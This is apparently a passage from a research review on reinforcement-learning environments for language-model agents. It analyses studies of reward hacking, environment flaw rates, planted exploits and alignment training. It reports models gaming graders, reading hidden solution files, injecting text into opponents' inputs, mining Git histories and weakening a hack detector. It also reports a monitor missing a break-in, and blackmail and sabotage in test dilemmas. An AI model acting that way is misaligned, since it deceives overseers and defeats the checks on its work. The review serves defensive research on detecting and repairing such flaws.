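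Liu and colleagues' study at Meta includes the most direct test of domain randomization on language model agents. The researchers repeated most of their single-environment training runs with random irrelevant text added to the observations, keeping the tasks, actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, the text described extra household objects, such as a dusty mug. In Sokoban, it listed things like broken crates at unreachable positions outside the room. In WebShop, it was advertisements, trivial product details and unsuitable products.

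Without the supervised warm-up, every attempt had added text: about 25 sentences per observation in ALFWorld, eight lines in Sokoban, and one detail and one advertisement on each WebShop product page. With the warm-up, half of the attempts had added text, and the amount in ALFWorld fell to about 16 sentences. The paper calls these amounts small, but 25 sentences would lengthen an average ALFWorld observation by roughly three quarters.

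The table shows success rates (%) in each held-out environment, first without and then with the added text in training. Each figure averages the last four checkpoints of the runs, which the team repeated three times.

| Warm-up | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Starting model | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| No | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
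| No | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| No | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| Yes | Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Yes | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| Yes | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Yes | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

The added text raised 11 of the 15 scores, lowered three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 2.8 points. For the three runs without a warm-up, the paper reports relative improvements of 32.6% to 42.5%, but the improvements calculated from its success rates are about 20% to 30%. Performance in the training environments changed little.

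This is evidence that random text limits the damage from narrow training. It is weaker evidence that the models learned to handle new environments, because 14 of the 15 scores with added text were still below the starting model's. The exception was ALFWorld after training in WebShop with a warm-up. The two largest gains without a warm-up were in WebShop, where the starting model had already trained for 20 steps, so those gains may reflect better memory of a familiar environment. Sokoban was the only environment that neither starting model had practiced. Adding text changed its four scores by −2.8, −1.8, +1.2 and +2.8 points.

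Liu and colleagues conclude that richer observations cause better transfer. But the added text made the observations both longer and more varied, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Adding the same fixed paragraph to every observation would separate the two effects.

The experiment measured task success and did not test which goal the model had learned. The added objects and advertisements never predicted the reward, so there was no proxy for the model to unlearn. Researchers could test goals by training a shopping agent in a store where the right product always comes first in the search results, then moving the product elsewhere in the results. Adding random advertisements to the training pages would not remove that cue, just as CoinRun's varied layouts still had the coin at the end of the level.

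### Safety gridworlds in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted another set of experiments from game agents, the small grid worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In some of these, the agent receives an *observed reward*, while a *hidden reward* measures what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden reward. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can earn observed reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

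Çağatan and Zhao represented each grid as text characters. In the prompt, they told the model which symbol represented it and that it could move up, down, left or right. They left out the goal, the reward and the safety rules so that models would not just imitate safe behavior from their training data. They tested four models, without training them further, in all nine grid worlds, with up to 50 steps per attempt.

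In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4, and the other three models also had large gaps between the two. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4, close to the maximum. Some safe behavior was accidental. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, the Qwen model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it.

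It is debatable whether these untrained models were hacking a reward, since the prompt never described one. Çağatan and Zhao tested this objection in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, closing about half the gap to the Thinking model, which had not been told the goal. They conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem. But a gain this large suggests that a good part of the original failure came from not knowing the task, and the remaining gap may reflect a difference in ability.

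They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The table shows approximate scores for the two larger models.

| Grid world | Model | Observed, before → after | Hidden, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B (two of three runs) | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
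| Boat Race | 14B | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

Training opened a gap of 15 to 22 points between observed reward and safe performance. The hidden scores in the paper's table still rose substantially, because the untrained models could barely play, although the paper concludes that training fails to improve safe performance. A fairer summary is that the models became more competent and used some of that competence to exploit the reward.

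Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to poor exploration, since a capable model quickly finds a rewarding behavior and stops trying alternatives. This explanation fits Boat Race, where completing laps would have earned more observed reward than the loop. It fits Absent Supervisor less well, because the unsupervised shortcut earns more than the safe path, so an agent that explored thoroughly would still prefer it. Neither a longer history nor finer credit assignment across steps fixed the problem, and a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it.

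The study didn't vary the number of environments, so it can't show whether a broader mix would have narrowed the gap. It does show that prior knowledge can help an agent find an exploit sooner, so the game results are too optimistic in this respect.

### Which lessons hold?

The lesson that competence takes many levels partly carries over to language models. The numbers of levels needed in the games don't apply to tasks that pretraining already covers. For instance, GPT-5-mini earned about the maximum score in a grid world where the player must reach a goal without falling into water, even though it hadn't trained there or been told the goal. But adding environments still helped in less familiar tasks, as the scaling experiment with RLVE's puzzles showed.

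Experiments with language models half confirm the lesson that features lose their influence only when training varies them. Models generally did not learn to prefer A when Mishra and colleagues shuffled the answers, but many did when the correct answer stayed in one place. However, the larger Qwen models resisted a cue that training never varied, so variation is not always necessary. Varying some cues may also weaken the influence of others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions where a misleading visual cue suggested the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on a diverse set of these cues made the models more accurate on questions with cues they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary questions. That was supervised training, and nobody seems to have shown the same effect for goals learned through reinforcement learning.

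The most useful lesson for developers is that a few distinguishing cases can change the goal an agent learns, but this remains largely untested in language models. Mishra and colleagues did not run the natural experiment, which would mix 2% of shuffled questions into training where A is otherwise always correct. The study of agents that chose tools by a superficial cue suggests that more than a few cases may be needed, since the effect largely disappeared only when the cue failed in about a fifth of cases.

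Mishra and colleagues tested whether distinguishing cases could repair a model afterward. They trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions, about three quarters of which had a correct answer other than A. Some models recovered almost completely. Others improved on math but kept choosing A elsewhere. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the questions on other subjects, and the model still chose the killing option in 70% of samples when it came first. A developer who tested only math could have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the proxy.

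A language model can also learn to treat the distinguishing cases as a separate context. Barzdukas and colleagues used supervised examples to build models containing several policies, each of which answered questions with certain labels and refused the rest. In the simplest case, training on questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on identical questions labeled B from 40% to zero. With six labels, training on any three taught the model to refuse the other three. These artificial models show only that such a failure is possible. The possibility matters because language models can often recognize what kind of task they face.

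Adding a few more tasks of the usual kind can't supply cases where satisfying the grader differs from pursuing the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues created such cases to measure reward-seeking, but it is still unclear whether training on them would remove it or only teach the model to recognize the test. Some of their models already treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

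## How many environments are flawed, and what does repairing them achieve?

Published flaw rates range from a few percent of a collection to about two-thirds, depending partly on what the auditors were looking for. Repairing an environment removes the reward for cheating, and small experiments suggest this works well if done before the model has learned to cheat. The evidence from large training runs is less direct.

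### When environments arrive faster than reviewers can check them

A developer who adds environments quickly can end up with a larger share of flawed ones as well as a larger number. Suppose that a share $f_0$ of new environments is exploitable, that reviewers have time to check a share $v$ of them, and that each check finds and fixes a flaw with probability $c$. The share still exploitable when training begins is

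$$f = f_0(1 - vc)$$

Suppose $f_0$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.8. If a team adds 100 environments a month and checks them all, $f$ is 0.02 and two exploitable environments get through each month. If the team starts adding 400 a month with the same reviewers, $v$ falls to 0.25 and $f$ rises to 0.08, so 32 get through.

Anthropic described a similar problem in August 2026. The company had been building tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to hack rewards. These tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them.

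In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a specification for rewards and environments, and asked each environment's owners to test and fix it. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before another training run could use it. The review flagged over 10% of the production mix, and the company reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

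That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigured software and leaves out any flaws the review missed, so it is not the share of graders that a model could fool. But a model can also learn to cheat from broken tasks, because an exploit is the only source of reward when no honest attempt can pass. Anthropic says environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

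Some human reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. When most environments are sound, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, and reviewers may start dismissing flags too readily. For example, if 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, a monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces 80 correct flags and 90 false ones.

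### What outside audits have found

ClawBeat, a news aggregator, reported in *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) that Xiaomi had released about 7,000 training tasks with automatic graders alongside MiMo-V2.6. Two months later, CMLKevin and Sun wrote in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026) that two-thirds of Xiaomi's released environments had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to a repository. Their post links to a Vals AI article on reward hacking in MiMo but gives no method or sample size for the two-thirds figure. The figure probably applies only to coding tasks, because tasks without a repository have no Git log.

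The figure doesn't show how often models used the leak to cheat. The figure is still surprising, because Xiaomi had run a "hack agent" on its environments until the agent found no more exploits. If the released tasks are the ones used in training, either the agent missed a well-known leak or Xiaomi blocked access to the log some other way, such as through the harness.

CMLKevin and Sun also say that Chinese laboratories assign too few people to finding such flaws, partly because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. They estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They plan to offer audits to these laboratories, so they stand to benefit if the problem looks serious.

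Benchmarks have similar flaws, which matters for training because some developers turn benchmarks into environments. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that searched the Git history of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug fixing, and found information about later versions of the code. It also reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

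Other audits found lower rates, about 12% for Reasoning Gym and 6.9% for one set of software tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the two-thirds reported for Xiaomi. A pipeline that fails to delete later commits can repeat the same leak in thousands of tasks, while a library of hand-written puzzles is more likely to contain separate mistakes. The repeated leak gives the model far more practice at one exploit, but the developer can fix it everywhere with a single change to the pipeline.

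Ordinary programming mistakes can create an exploit. *Steering RL Training*, which benchmarks remedies for reward hacking in coding tasks, uses an environment where the model's program can replace the function that tests it. A researcher could introduce this flaw by defining the tests in setup code that runs before the model's code. If the model replaces the function, the grader calls the replacement, which can report success whether or not the program works.

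### Could one model's flaws carry over to the next?

Developers use models to write and check environments, so a model that has learned to cheat could affect how its successor trains. It might write graders that accept the shortcuts it would take itself, or approve such graders when it reviews them. The successor would then learn from more flawed tasks and might build worse environments itself.

Models already do much of this work, though not always reliably. MiniMax's *Post training experience and insights for agent models* describes agents that build a sandbox for each pull request and reports that some builds fail until experts adjust the agent's workflow. Failed builds are easy to notice, but the builder agents in *SWE-Universe* made a more worrying mistake when they wrote grading scripts that looked for the maintainers' fix without running the code.

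There is also some evidence that a model's bad habits can affect its work on safeguards. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to hack sometimes tried to weaken a hack-detection tool. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

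The quality of training data written by a model can strongly affect the model that learns from it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write example conversations for alignment training. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they wanted to remove. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests with this step and 19% without it.

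That experiment was about example answers rather than graders, and none of these studies follows the whole cycle, in which a flawed environment trains a model that then builds flawed environments for the next one. The risk is plausible, but nobody has measured its size. More capable models may also reduce it by finding flaws that earlier reviewers missed.

### Planting exploits to count them

A developer who repairs environments needs a way to check whether models have stopped cheating. Reading transcripts is slow, and a language model judge can miss hacks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instead plant exploits that a program can detect. They wrap an existing environment in extra software that passes on every action, and define each planted hack $h$ as a function

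$$h(\text{obs}, a) \in \{0, 1\}$$

that equals 1 if action $a$, taken after observation $\text{obs}$, triggers the exploit. The original reward stays the same.

The researchers applied this to 21 text games from a collection called TextArena. The wrapper gives the model a simulated file system in addition to the game's normal moves, with four kinds of planted hack:

- A hidden file contains the solution, such as the secret word in Wordle.
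- The game's source code, which the model can read, contains a bug. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug allows a larger disk on top of a smaller one.
- In two-player games, a file reveals the opponent's instructions.
- Another file lets the model insert text into what its opponent sees.

The *hack rate* is the share of attempts in which the model triggers at least one hack. In the main comparison, an attempt consists of three consecutive games, and the model remembers the earlier ones. The table shows hack rates (%) for six of the 12 models, all released by spring 2026.

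| Model | Hidden solution | Bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edit opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Mean of all 12 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

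A model's low rate on one kind of hack does not reliably predict its rate on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs the least of any model but edited its opponent's input by far the most. A developer who tested for only one kind of exploit could badly misjudge a model, so variety is useful in tests for hacking whether or not it helps in training. The samples are small, however. GPT-5.4's 28% rate of exploiting bugs corresponds to about seven of 25 attempts.

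In separate experiments, Roth and colleagues changed one condition at a time.

Three single-player games were made harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks in Tower of Hanoi and scrambling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models and three games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty. This fits the earlier calculation that a model gains more from an exploit as its chance of honest success falls.

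Telling models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further, but not to zero. Pressure to win had little effect. Claude and Gemini even hacked less when told that more was at stake, for example that they would be replaced if they lost.

Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered all of them. They often played several games before their first hack, and almost always hacked again afterward. A model that has found the solution file remembers where it is, so the second hack takes much less effort than the first. This explains part of the pattern more simply than the paper's description of hacking as "addictive".

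The method counts actions reliably, but it doesn't always show whether an action was cheating. The Wordle prompt didn't forbid reading other files, so a model might open the solution file out of curiosity. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues cite reasoning transcripts in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, which supports counting those cases as cheating.

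These experiments tested existing models without training them. Comparisons of broad and narrow training lack hack counts, which a program could provide if the same hacks were planted in both runs. A developer would need to keep some kinds of hack out of training, because the model might learn to avoid only the ones it had seen.

### What repair can and cannot fix

The clearest evidence for repair comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who kept a model from learning to hack by removing the few hacks from its supervised examples. Conversely, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in their simulations after that training, but never before it. Anthropic believes that its work to monitor and reduce hacks in spring 2026 is a major reason its production models are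 less dangerous. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not published results comparing models trained on an ordinary mix of environments with and without the repairs.

Fixing a grader after the model has learned to exploit it may not be enough to correct the model's behavior. When Anthropic found bad habits in Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed the environments and also returned to an earlier checkpoint. Yudelson and Ivanov found in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that hacking can also spread beyond the environments that reward it. A few unrepaired environments could therefore affect behavior in the repaired ones.

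Comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* raise another limitation. If a developer fixes every environment and the model stops hacking, the model may be honest or may just no longer see an opportunity. The discussion suggests the equivalent of police sting operations, in which the developer leaves known exploits in place and penalizes models that use them. Planted hacks would work well for this because a program can detect every use. But the model might learn to recognize the traps and still use exploits that nobody had planted.

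Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* argues that treating reward hacking only as a problem of badly specified rewards leads to little advice beyond "just make your rewards better". The company proposes also studying when and why hacks emerge during training, and has built environments for this with hidden rewards for certain keywords. Knowing when a hack is likely to appear would help developers decide where to look for flaws to repair. Qi and colleagues expect some hacks to survive any repair effort, and recommend combining repair with monitoring and inoculation prompting.

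Some misbehavior doesn't come from a flawed reward. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that it had renewed its efforts to "fix and remove" environments that encourage misaligned behavior, and that reducing hacking gets harder as models advance. It also looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Such reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more frequent during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. If so, repairing graders would do little to remove it. Adding alignment environments to the mix reduced biased reasoning in a held-out test.

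### Alignment training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about which kinds of alignment training generalize. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. They attribute the models' misbehavior mainly to gaps in safety training, rather than to rewards for bad behavior. That training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

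The most obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. Another was to train on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice instead of acting. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior after each kind of training.

| Training examples | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
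| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit, while training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in held-out audits. A developer who tested only on the dilemmas would have judged the two methods equally good. A developer who repairs a grader and then tests the model only on the exploit the repair removed could make the same mistake.

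The researchers also tested variety in the safety environments themselves. They took environments in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) to some of them. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. With these additions, the model improved on the dilemmas slightly but noticeably faster during reinforcement learning.

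This is some of the most direct evidence that varying environments can improve a model's alignment as well as its skills. But the dilemmas also involve tools, so the additions made training more like the test in that respect. The gain may come from filling a specific gap in the training environments, like moving the coin in CoinRun, rather than from variety in general.

None of this shows that alignment training prevents reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk in environments that encourage it, and the results of Khursheed and colleagues support this caution.

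### Repair or more environments?

None of these studies directly compares repairing environments with adding more of them. The controlled experiments on breadth measure success at unfamiliar tasks, while the evidence for repair is about hacking. Changes between model generations don't show which works better either. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but that drop could come from better graders, alignment training, greater skill or a combination of these.

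A developer can reduce the incentive to exploit by repairing fewer environments than it would have to add for the same effect. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 environments are exploitable. Repairing 50 of them lowers the share from 10% to 5%. Getting the same reduction by adding environments would take 1,000 new ones if none were exploitable, or about 1,670 if 2% were.

The calculation leaves out any capability that new environments might add, and it treats all flaws as equally easy to find and exploit. A direct test would start with one flawed mix of environments and spend equal budgets on repairing it in one run and expanding it in another. Counting hacks and honest successes in the same held-out environments would then show the effect of each change.
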